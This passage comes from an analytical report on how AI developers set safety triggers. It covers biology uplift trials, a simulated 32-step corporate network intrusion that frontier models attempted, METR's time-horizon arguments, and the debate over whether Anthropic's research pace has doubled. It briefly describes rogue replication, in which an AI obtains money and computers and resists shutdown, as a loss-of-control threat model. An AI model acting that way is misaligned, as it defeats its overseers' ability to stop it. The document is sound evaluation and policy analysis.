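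So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a modest one.

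The trial also provides evidence only about mid-2025 models. GPT-5 became available six weeks into it, and the 2026 models in the table score higher on the VCT. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since people with better tools or more practice might get more help from the same models. However, they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

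Some of their observations help explain why good test scores did not lead to finished work. Experts write the test questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. Participants may also have used the models badly, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture. But the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells than the rest.

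If a developer had promised to act when a model beat experts on the VCT, Claude Opus 4 would have triggered that commitment in May 2025. The trigger would probably have been early as a warning that novices could now do the laboratory work. Anthropic did apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4 that month, but only because it could no longer rule out the danger.

### Why one improved stage may change little

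Anterola and colleagues break an attack into stages. Their biological model has six, from planning to avoiding detection, and an attacker has to get through all of them:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

Each $p_i$ is the chance of getting through stage $i$, given success at all the earlier ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attack has four stages with chances of 50%, 10%, 20% and 10%. The chance of completing the attack is then 0.1%. A model that made the first stage certain would double that to 0.2%, while a model that raised the second stage from 10% to 50% would increase it fivefold, to 0.5%. Perfect help at a stage with chance $p$ can multiply the total by at most $1/p$, so help can add the least at stages where attackers already do fairly well.

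Biology tests mostly cover the stages of an attack that depend on information. Models have saturated the written questions about planning, and the VCT covers some of the practical knowledge needed later. Hardly any accepted tests cover the physical stages. A model's scores could therefore rise for years while the chance of a completed attack barely changed, or the physical stages could become easier without public scores reflecting it.

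Anterola and colleagues give two reasons not to take much comfort from this. First, some stages can be passed by more than one route. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success and either is enough, the chance of passing the stage is 19%. Second, they argue that laboratory automation and specialised design software are already weakening the physical barriers.

Modest help at every stage could also have a large combined effect. A 1.4-fold gain at each of the four stages in the example would nearly quadruple the total. Whether gains multiply like this is unclear. Three 1.4-fold gains would multiply to about 2.7-fold, but Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the benefit for their whole three-task sequence at only about 1.3-fold.

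### A floor for cyber but not for biology

Anterola and colleagues wanted to propose a minimum trigger for every company in each field. They looked for a test that leading models had not saturated, that people outside one company had validated, and that was directly relevant to the danger, preferably covering the whole attack. They found one for cyber operations but none for biology, where the tests they found met only some of these conditions. Anthropic's trials come closest to the real danger, but nobody else can repeat them.

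Biology also lacks a record to check the model against. Researchers can compare an estimate of cyber risk with breach reports, known software flaws and simulated attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the baseline rate is effectively zero, so experts have to estimate the chances for each stage. Careful interviewing can make their estimates more consistent, but researchers have no outcomes to use to correct them.

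The paper describes what a floor for biology would need but does not set one. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, with a range for their uncertainty, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The trigger would fire if the 90th percentile of the simulated overall gain passed a level set in advance, such as 2 times. The gain would have to come from the stages that currently hold attackers back. An expert-level VCT score would be only a precondition, and since models already meet it, it would not affect whether the trigger fires.

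### Thirty-two steps through a company network

The cyber floor is based on a simulated corporate network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a full attack takes 32 steps. This test is closer to the harm than separate hacking puzzles are, because the model has to use what it gains at one step in the next. Scores on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 such puzzles, had already reached about 93%. The table gives the results that Anterola and colleagues collected for the simulated network. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, except for GPT-4o, which had 10 million.

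| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

An earlier report had Mythos Preview completing 3 of 10, and its average of 22 steps may date from that round.

Under the proposed floor, a model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of full completions was distinguishable from zero, with the token budget, harness and number of attempts fixed beforehand. Anterola and colleagues prefer this to a threshold such as 5% because no model had completed the range before 2026, and a first success is hard to dispute. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run doesn't trigger the stronger safeguards by itself.

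That safeguard does not work as intended. With the paper's Clopper–Pearson interval, a single success in ten attempts puts the lower limit at about 0.25%, which is above zero, so one lucky run would set off the trigger. Missed alarms are a bigger problem, because a model that truly succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts about one time in three. Thirty attempts would cut that chance to about 4%. The paper lists Opus 4.6's success rate as under 5%, but ten failures out of ten are compatible with a rate as high as 31%.

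The second link, from completing the range to doing harm, is much weaker. Every attempt on the range starts from the same foothold in the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to global cybercrime damage, from a baseline of roughly $500 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the increase would come from phishing, email fraud and common malware. These are mass attacks by people with little skill, and completing a 32-step intrusion is not a good measure of how much a model helps with them.

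The dollar figures are rough, as the researchers acknowledge. The baseline alone could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion, many of the other inputs are assumptions, and the estimate leaves out the benefit to defenders of using the same models. It does illustrate how much access matters. To keep the added harm under $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The range cannot show whether a developer's vetting and monitoring achieve that.

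For this reason Anterola and colleagues justify the floor by the change from no completed attacks to some, not by the dollar estimate. They use the floor to decide when to look more closely.

### What METR thought a 20-hour horizon would mean

In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two abilities that it considers precursors to autonomous AI systems taking control from people. One is speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other is rogue replication, in which a system obtains the money and computers it needs to run independently and resists being shut down. METR had already judged both very unlikely to follow from modest improvements on GPT-5.

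GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% task horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR projected that OpenAI's models could reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 if they improved for six months at the fast end of the past trend. It took 20 hours as a cautious upper limit, partly because of confidential information from OpenAI, and considered even a 20-hour horizon below what either danger would require.

If a researcher must spend a fraction $r$ of the time the work took without AI on checking and correcting the AI's output, the speed-up cannot exceed $1/r$, however fast the AI works. If checking takes a fifth of that time, for example, the limit is fivefold. METR thinks that understanding and correcting AI-written code often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, so a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do nearly all the engineering with very little oversight. A model with a 20-hour horizon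 at 50% is unlikely to manage this, because it would probably still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. Rogue replication would require even more reliability, because police and fraud investigators would be trying to stop it.

METR also expected models to do worse in practice than on its tasks. Earlier agents could solve hour-long programming problems and still make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR therefore treated the horizon as a rough upper limit on real ability.

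This means that a time horizon below 20 hours can rule danger out. METR did not claim that a model above 20 hours would be dangerous, so a developer that used the figure as a trigger for drastic action would be misinterpreting it. Six months later, METR warned that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours, so the chart could no longer be used to confirm that a strong model was below 20 hours.

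METR has since moved towards measuring the danger itself. For AI research, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing how much automation speeds up the growth of capabilities inside a company. This skips the first link but requires access that outsiders rarely get.

### Code that passes and code that people would use

Researchers can compare test results with ordinary work most easily in software. In METR's study of SWE-bench Verified, maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written each one. The fixes came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests.

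Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%. After adjusting for this, models' success rates were still about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the automatic tests. Some of the models' rejected fixes broke other code or didn't solve the problem, so style was not the only reason for rejection.

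The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise a rejected fix. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults, so the gap partly reflects how people use the models rather than a fixed limit on their ability.

A similar gap appeared in an early 2025 trial with experienced programmers working on their own projects. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. When METR gave an AI agent some of the same tasks, the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review.

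Test tasks differ from real work in ways researchers have long known about. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences: a program can score every task, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom do lasting damage. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did it well.

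The largest claimed gap between benchmark estimates and performance in real work comes from Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 on how often AI completes their internal research tasks of different lengths. By his reading, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the AI's tools.

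Naam's ratios imply benchmark horizons of about 9 hours and 6 hours, which nobody measured directly. They come from a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The METR chart he reproduces ends at 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

The two sides of the comparison may also assume people who work at different speeds. METR times people who are new to the code, and Naam acknowledges that specialists may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's and Google's task lengths reflect the time their own specialists would need, a tenfold correction reduces the gaps from 33 and 41 times to about 3 and 4 times, which is still large.

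### Can a test still warn if the gap is stable?

A test that overstates ability could still give a good warning if it always did so by the same factor. Suppose the horizon measured by the test is always 33 times the real one, and both double every four months. Thirty-three is about five doublings, so real ability would trail the test by about 20 months. A developer could allow for that lag when choosing the threshold.

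If the test horizon and the real one grow at different speeds, any correction for the gap between them goes out of date. With the test horizon doubling every four months and the real one every six, the gap doubles each year. A fixed trigger would then fire earlier and earlier relative to the danger, which wastes effort and reduces trust. A shrinking gap is worse, because the danger arrives sooner than the developer planned for.

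Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the real horizon at OpenAI lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. This may be right, but the trend predicts only about one doubling in four months. A change in the tasks researchers give to models could hide an improvement of that size, and they probably do hand over more awkward tasks as models get better.

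METR's maintainer study offers weak evidence for the same conclusion. Success by the maintainers' standard rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than success on the automatic tests (standard error 5.5). Among only the models that led the field at their release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend. For one of the three projects, the gap between the two success rates appeared to narrow.

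Other evidence suggests that rising benchmark results were an early sign of a real change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, describes METR's autumn 2026 investigation at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the change. About 18 months earlier, a study had found that AI tools were slowing experienced programmers down. The two studies measured different things, so comparing them doesn't show how fast the tools became useful. But a company that had dismissed long task horizons because the tools were not yet useful would have had little time to reconsider.

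The cyber range shows how a gap can close abruptly. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the best average only doubled, from 11 steps to 22, while full completions went from none in 15 attempts to 6 in 10. Success on a task with many sequential steps tends to jump in this way. If each of 32 steps had an independent 90% chance of success, the whole attack would succeed about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it would succeed 19% of the time, and at 98% more than half the time, though a test of single steps would show only the rise from 90% to 98%.

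Biology has only one trial, run at one point in time, so nobody can say whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Hong and colleagues' participants had four hours of training in how to use the models. Users with more practice could narrow the gap without any change in the models or their VCT scores.

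## Can the speed of progress be the trigger instead of a fixed line?

Much of the danger of AI that automates AI research is that new abilities could arrive faster than people can test them or build safeguards. A trigger based on the rate of progress responds to this directly, and nobody has to decide at which score the danger begins. Anthropic's policy contains such a trigger, set at twice the earlier rate. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true figure could be above or below 2.

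### Many benchmarks on one scale

To compare the rate of progress in 2026 with the rate in 2024, a tester needs a measure that works in both years, and few benchmarks last that long. The ECI gets round this by applying to whole benchmarks the curve that exam designers apply to single questions. Epoch AI gives each model $m$ an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $a_b$. The predicted score is

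$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A computer then finds the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together come closest to the actual scores.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a steepness of 0.1. A model with an ability of 140 scores 88% on the older benchmark, which puts that benchmark's difficulty at 120, and 12% on the newer one, which puts its difficulty at 160. A later model that scores 50% on the newer benchmark then has an ability of 160, even if nobody runs it on the older one. This works as long as enough models have taken both benchmarks. If leaked questions have raised those models' scores on one of the benchmarks, the error carries over into later ratings.

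A trigger based on the rate of progress counts every point on the index equally. Each point adds the same amount to a model's log-odds on a given benchmark, but ten points near 160 may bring far more danger than ten points near 130.

The AECI includes internal tests and unreleased models, so it tracks Anthropic's progress more closely than the public index can, but outsiders cannot recompute it.

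### Testing for a change of slope

Scores are so noisy that almost any series appears to speed up somewhere. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted scores outside the data used to fit it. The paper compared eight curves on each of four measures. The simplest was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

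Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, measured its error over the following six months, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the process. A curve that bends only to follow noise predicts the later data poorly. Epoch AI then removed single observations, or a tenth of the data at a time, to see whether a different curve would have performed best. It also repeated the analysis with scores interpolated day by day between records, because a company that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster when it isn't.

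Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's task horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, started higher and then improved about two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, a set-up developers have not trained for, although Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

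This method is better at detecting a change than at measuring its size. Several other curves predicted the scores about as well as the pair of lines, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. A trigger needs a precise rate because it fires at a particular multiple.

### Anthropic's doubled-rate clause

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 2 April 2026, gives two ways for models to reach its threshold for automated research. The models could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has two conditions:

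- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, compared with the rate it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to the research.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, so that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration.

A footnote defines "double" as making two years of progress, at the baseline rate, in one year. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, "effective" compute grows ninefold, so in a doubled year it would have to grow about 81-fold. On an index that normally rises in a straight line, doubling means twice the slope. The footnote also distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

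The policy doesn't specify an index, a baseline period or a confidence level. The words "observe or expect" allow Anthropic to act on a forecast, and "plausible" requires only weak evidence of the cause. Anthropic determines whether its own models have met the conditions.

The planned response is substantial but does not include a pause. Anthropic plans ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, logs of all critical development work that AI will search for threats, and systematic checks for dangerous behaviour in its models. It recommends a more demanding standard to the whole industry, under which a company would make a strong argument that even state-backed thieves or its own chief executive could not use its models to cause a catastrophe.

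Anthropic has since revised the clause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a post Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in her own name, summarises the version that took effect in July. To trigger the clause, progress must now be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. People can at least look up this historical baseline, unlike the hypothetical one it replaced.

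### A fivefold rate as a common minimum

Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger based on the rate of progress that would apply to every company. Their procedure is to measure progress on an index, establish a baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. They use it only for automated research, which could worsen many dangers at once and so doesn't fit their method of estimating harm along particular paths. They say their floor of five times the baseline covers the language the three major companies already use.

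A trigger set at five times a baseline of 16 points a year requires a rate of 80 points a year, or 20 points in three months. On Epoch AI's scale, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5, which came out more than a year later. A trigger this high would hardly ever produce a false alarm, but a company could progress at three times the baseline rate for years without setting it off.

Claude Mythos Preview, their test case, scored 2.7 times the baseline, which is below their line but above Anthropic's. That figure is calculated from two models' scores, released 134 days apart. If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the range within two standard errors is about 2.0 to 3.5 times the baseline. Choosing models on either side of a jump also gives the steepest slope in the series.

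### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's study is the most thorough attempt so far to find out whether a company has reached a rate trigger. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

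According to the report, which Zvi quotes at length, METR could see benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, volumes of code, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 staff on agreed subjects, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

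Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

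The main published evidence is a faster rise in Anthropic's AECI scores, which since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, puts the new rate at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

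The estimate changes a good deal with the choice of data and method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights the spread across METR's own alternatives. The table shows this spread alongside estimates from other sources.

| Estimated speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 |
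| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | METR's main estimate, with newer unreleased models |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | METR's range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks |
| 1.4 | METR's estimate with models from all developers |
| 1.63, plus a one-off jump | dprkay's redrawing of METR's chart |
| About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later growth look too steep and weaken the finding considerably. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would not weaken the finding considerably.

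In dprkay's version, the one-off jump comes with the first Mythos model. A jump raises the score only once, but fitting a single straight line through it makes part of the jump look like a lasting increase in the rate. dprkay thinks METR's data rule out a jump with no later acceleration, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, which is below Anthropic's threshold, fits them quite well.

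According to Zvi, METR's team had not foreseen substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. That makes it less likely that METR found acceleration because it expected to, but nobody else can see the evidence, and METR's surprise does not make up for that.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own line?

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) notes that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests of AI research were starting to saturate.

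The private version of the report came closer to the line, with a central estimate just under 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

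In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main study, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

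By November Anthropic had changed its position, writing in the registration document for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. After reading METR's study and the July policy, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. She had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted version.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the day METR published. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR and that AI is speeding up the company's research, though it is hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how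 to go faster. He promised a report within weeks on the company's own analysis and on where it stands against its policy.

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the line at 2, so we can't tell from the published numbers who is right. Anthropic has crossed the line by the upper limit, is just short of it by the central estimate of 1.9, and is well short of it by the lower limit. If the interval is treated as a probability distribution, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is slightly below 50%. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable given METR's overall judgement of "around twice", and Anthropic's "imminently" is reasonable given the central estimate. The clause doesn't specify how sure anyone has to be, so both can claim to be applying it.

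### How long a doubled slope takes to show

Suppose that models normally gain 15 points a year, a developer gets one score every two months, and each score is about 1.5 points off the underlying trend. Scatter of this size is realistic. dprkay infers that two of the unreleased models in METR's data are other versions of models Anthropic released, and their scores differ from those of the released versions by 1.6 to 1.7 points.

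If the rate changes, the uncertainty of the new slope after $n$ scores is

$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

where $SE$ is the standard error, $\sigma$ is the scatter of 1.5 points, and $\Delta$ is the gap between scores, one sixth of a year. A common rule treats two slopes as different if they are at least two standard errors apart. A doubled rate of 30 points a year is 15 above the baseline and 7.5 above a rate of 22.5, which is 1.5 times the baseline.

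| Months since the change | Scores | Two standard errors, in points a year | Does 30 stand apart from 15? | Does 30 stand apart from 22.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25.5 | No | No |
| 4 | 3 | 12.7 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 4 | 8.0 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 5 | 5.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | 7 | 3.4 | Yes | Yes |

So a developer can typically tell after about four months that progress has sped up, and after about eight months whether the rate has doubled or risen by only 50%. At four months, the developer would still miss a real doubling by chance about one time in three, falling to about one time in 25 at six months. In eight months at the doubled rate, models gain 20 points, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A safeguard that takes a year to build would arrive even later.

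The example is also easier than the real case, because it assumes that the developer knows exactly what the old rate was and when it changed. After twelve months, the example would give an interval of roughly 1.7 to 2.1 around an estimate of 1.9. METR also had about a year of data, and its interval is nearly three times as wide.

Waiting also doesn't help much when the true rate is close to the line. In the example, it takes nearly two years to distinguish 1.9 times the old rate from 2 times. If a commitment requires the lower limit of the interval to pass 2, a company whose models really improve at exactly twice the old rate will almost never trigger it, however long it collects data.

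More frequent scores shorten the wait, but not by much. After four months, a developer that tested every month would have five scores instead of three, and two standard errors would fall from 12.7 points a year to 11.4. The gain will be smaller if the monthly scores come from successive versions of one model, because their errors will tend to go in the same direction.

### Twice as fast as what?

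A rate trigger compares the recent rate of progress with an earlier baseline rate, and the baseline deserves as much attention as the recent rate. Small changes in the baseline can determine whether Anthropic has crossed its line. The table compares the recent trend of 29 points a year with several baselines.

| Baseline, in points a year | Where it comes from | Recent trend as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
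| 14.5 | The value at which the trend just reaches the line | 2.0 |
| 15.3 | Implied by METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| 16 | Used by Anterola and colleagues | 1.8 |
| 18 | The rate without AI's help, on METR's guess about causes | 1.6 |

The last row follows the April wording of the clause. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, other causes would have added 0.18, so without AI's help Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.18 times the old rate. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives 1.6. Read literally, the April clause would not take effect until progress reached about 2.7 times the old rate, if the 80% share stayed the same. This arithmetic assumes that the effects of the causes add together, which METR does not claim. Still, it shows that the July rewording matters, because the same evidence is well short of the threshold under the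 April wording and almost at it under the July wording.

A historical baseline is easier to check, but someone still has to choose the period. METR used March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. The July wording guards against this by using the fastest sustained earlier rate as the baseline. But "sustained" needs a definition, because a short fast stretch could raise the baseline enough to hide a real speed-up.

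Which company's history to use as the baseline is also debatable. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread dating from 2024, nostalgebraist commented on METR's findings that OpenAI's models had a similar break in 2024. Their slope on the ECI roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025. Each company has therefore doubled its pace once, and the industry is not progressing at four times the original rate. By this account, Anthropic's present speed would look dramatic compared with its own past but only moderately fast compared with OpenAI's recent record.

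### What caused the acceleration?

The clause depends on what causes the acceleration because when AI speeds up AI research, better models lead to faster research, which leads to better models. If Anthropic had just hired many more researchers instead, the pace would rise and then level off.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the study, Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. Staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

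Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

An estimate from the volume of code has a similar limit, because even a correct one would measure productivity, which Anthropic's footnote distinguishes from the rate of progress. Kwa (2026) of METR started from Anthropic's claim that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if the code was as good and as compact as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at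 METR disagree with his assumptions.

nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation: Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale training for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's break in 2024, because the agents of the time were not good enough, so a similar break at Anthropic need not have a different cause. METR partly agrees, since it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. For its conclusion to hold, AI's help must have taken over as those causes faded, at a pace that kept the slope high. That could well have happened, but the public evidence for it is thin.

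This hardly matters under Anthropic's clause, which requires only that the cause be plausible, and it clearly is. That seems the right standard for a safety commitment, because proving the cause would take longer than measuring the slope, and a developer that waited for proof would lose the time the trigger was meant to provide. Ordinary research advances will cause some false alarms under this standard.

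### Which tests count towards the rate?

An index can show acceleration only in the abilities its benchmarks test. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's analysis focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in other areas. A company would have found clear acceleration if it had tied its trigger to the ECI, but none if it had used WeirdML V2.

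METR gives the same warning about the AECI, and limits its headline estimate to well-specified tasks for this reason. But the error could also go the other way, because METR says the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effect (*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report).

A developer that maintains its own index can also change the measured rate of progress by changing the tests. Adding internal benchmarks on which its newest models do especially well makes recent progress look faster, and dropping them makes it look slower. This may not be deliberate. Any team has to replace saturated tests, and it will choose new ones from the work that currently interests it. Outsiders could check for this effect if they could see scores with and without each test, but they can't for the AECI.

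The public index avoids this problem but covers only models that outsiders can test. Zvi notes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. nostalgebraist replies that Anthropic's break is visible in the ordinary ECI as well. Both are interpreting a small number of scores. The newest internal models moved the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, so the public measure was less informative when the answer mattered most.

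### Rates describe the past

A fitted slope averages the rate of progress over the whole period since the change, so it understates the current rate if progress is still speeding up. Suppose the rate climbs steadily from 1 to 3 times the baseline over a year. A straight line fitted to the year's scores has a slope of twice the baseline. A trigger set at that level therefore fires when the true rate is already three times the baseline, six months after it passed twice the baseline.

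This problem may be real. METR lists reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further and the automation of more research tasks. It also saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic's words "or expect" would let the company act on signs like these before the average catches up. But two honest forecasters may disagree by a factor of two, and a company under commercial pressure could choose the forecast of slower progress.

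Fast progress is not always dangerous, either. A developer far behind the leaders can double its pace for a year by adopting methods others have already worked out, and still end up with a weaker model than those already on sale. A rate trigger would require that developer to have safeguards for abilities its models do not have.

The opposite case is more serious. A company whose models gain a steady 15 points a year never sets off a rate trigger, but in two years they gain 30 points, nearly twice the 16 that separated Claude Mythos Preview from Opus 4.5. Even at that constant pace, models would eventually be able to complete the simulated network attack that none could finish in 2025. A company that settles at 1.9 times its old rate also avoids a trigger set at double. After two years its models have gained 57 points, compared with 60 at exactly double, a difference that would matter very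 little to anyone they could harm.

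## How could a trigger be written to withstand these faults?

A drafter can decide in advance what happens when a result is uncertain, a benchmark is no longer informative or no result exists, even though no drafting can keep a benchmark useful forever or shrink the margin of error on a task horizon. Most existing commitments leave these decisions to the company, which makes them after seeing the result.

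### Let the public score trigger only closer testing

The simplest protection is to attach only a small consequence to a public score. In METR's template for trailing developers, a high score leads only to fuller testing. The burden on the developer comes from that testing and from a yearly compliance audit by an outside organisation. The testing may include running several copies of the model together to get its best performance.

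This design does little for the leading companies, which still need a trigger for the expensive safeguards. Their models passed the template's reference scores long ago, so these companies are permanently in the second stage, and METR warns that its draft of that stage may not be adequate for them.

### Require any one measure, or at least two

Under METR's template, a high score on any one of the listed benchmarks is enough to trigger the commitment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading developers, similarly suggests one threshold for general ability and others for particular dangers, each sufficient alone. Separate thresholds are useful because a model trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one field while doing poorly on general benchmarks.

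Anterola and colleagues outline a trigger for biology that requires both expert-level test scores and evidence that the model helps attackers at the stages that hold them back.

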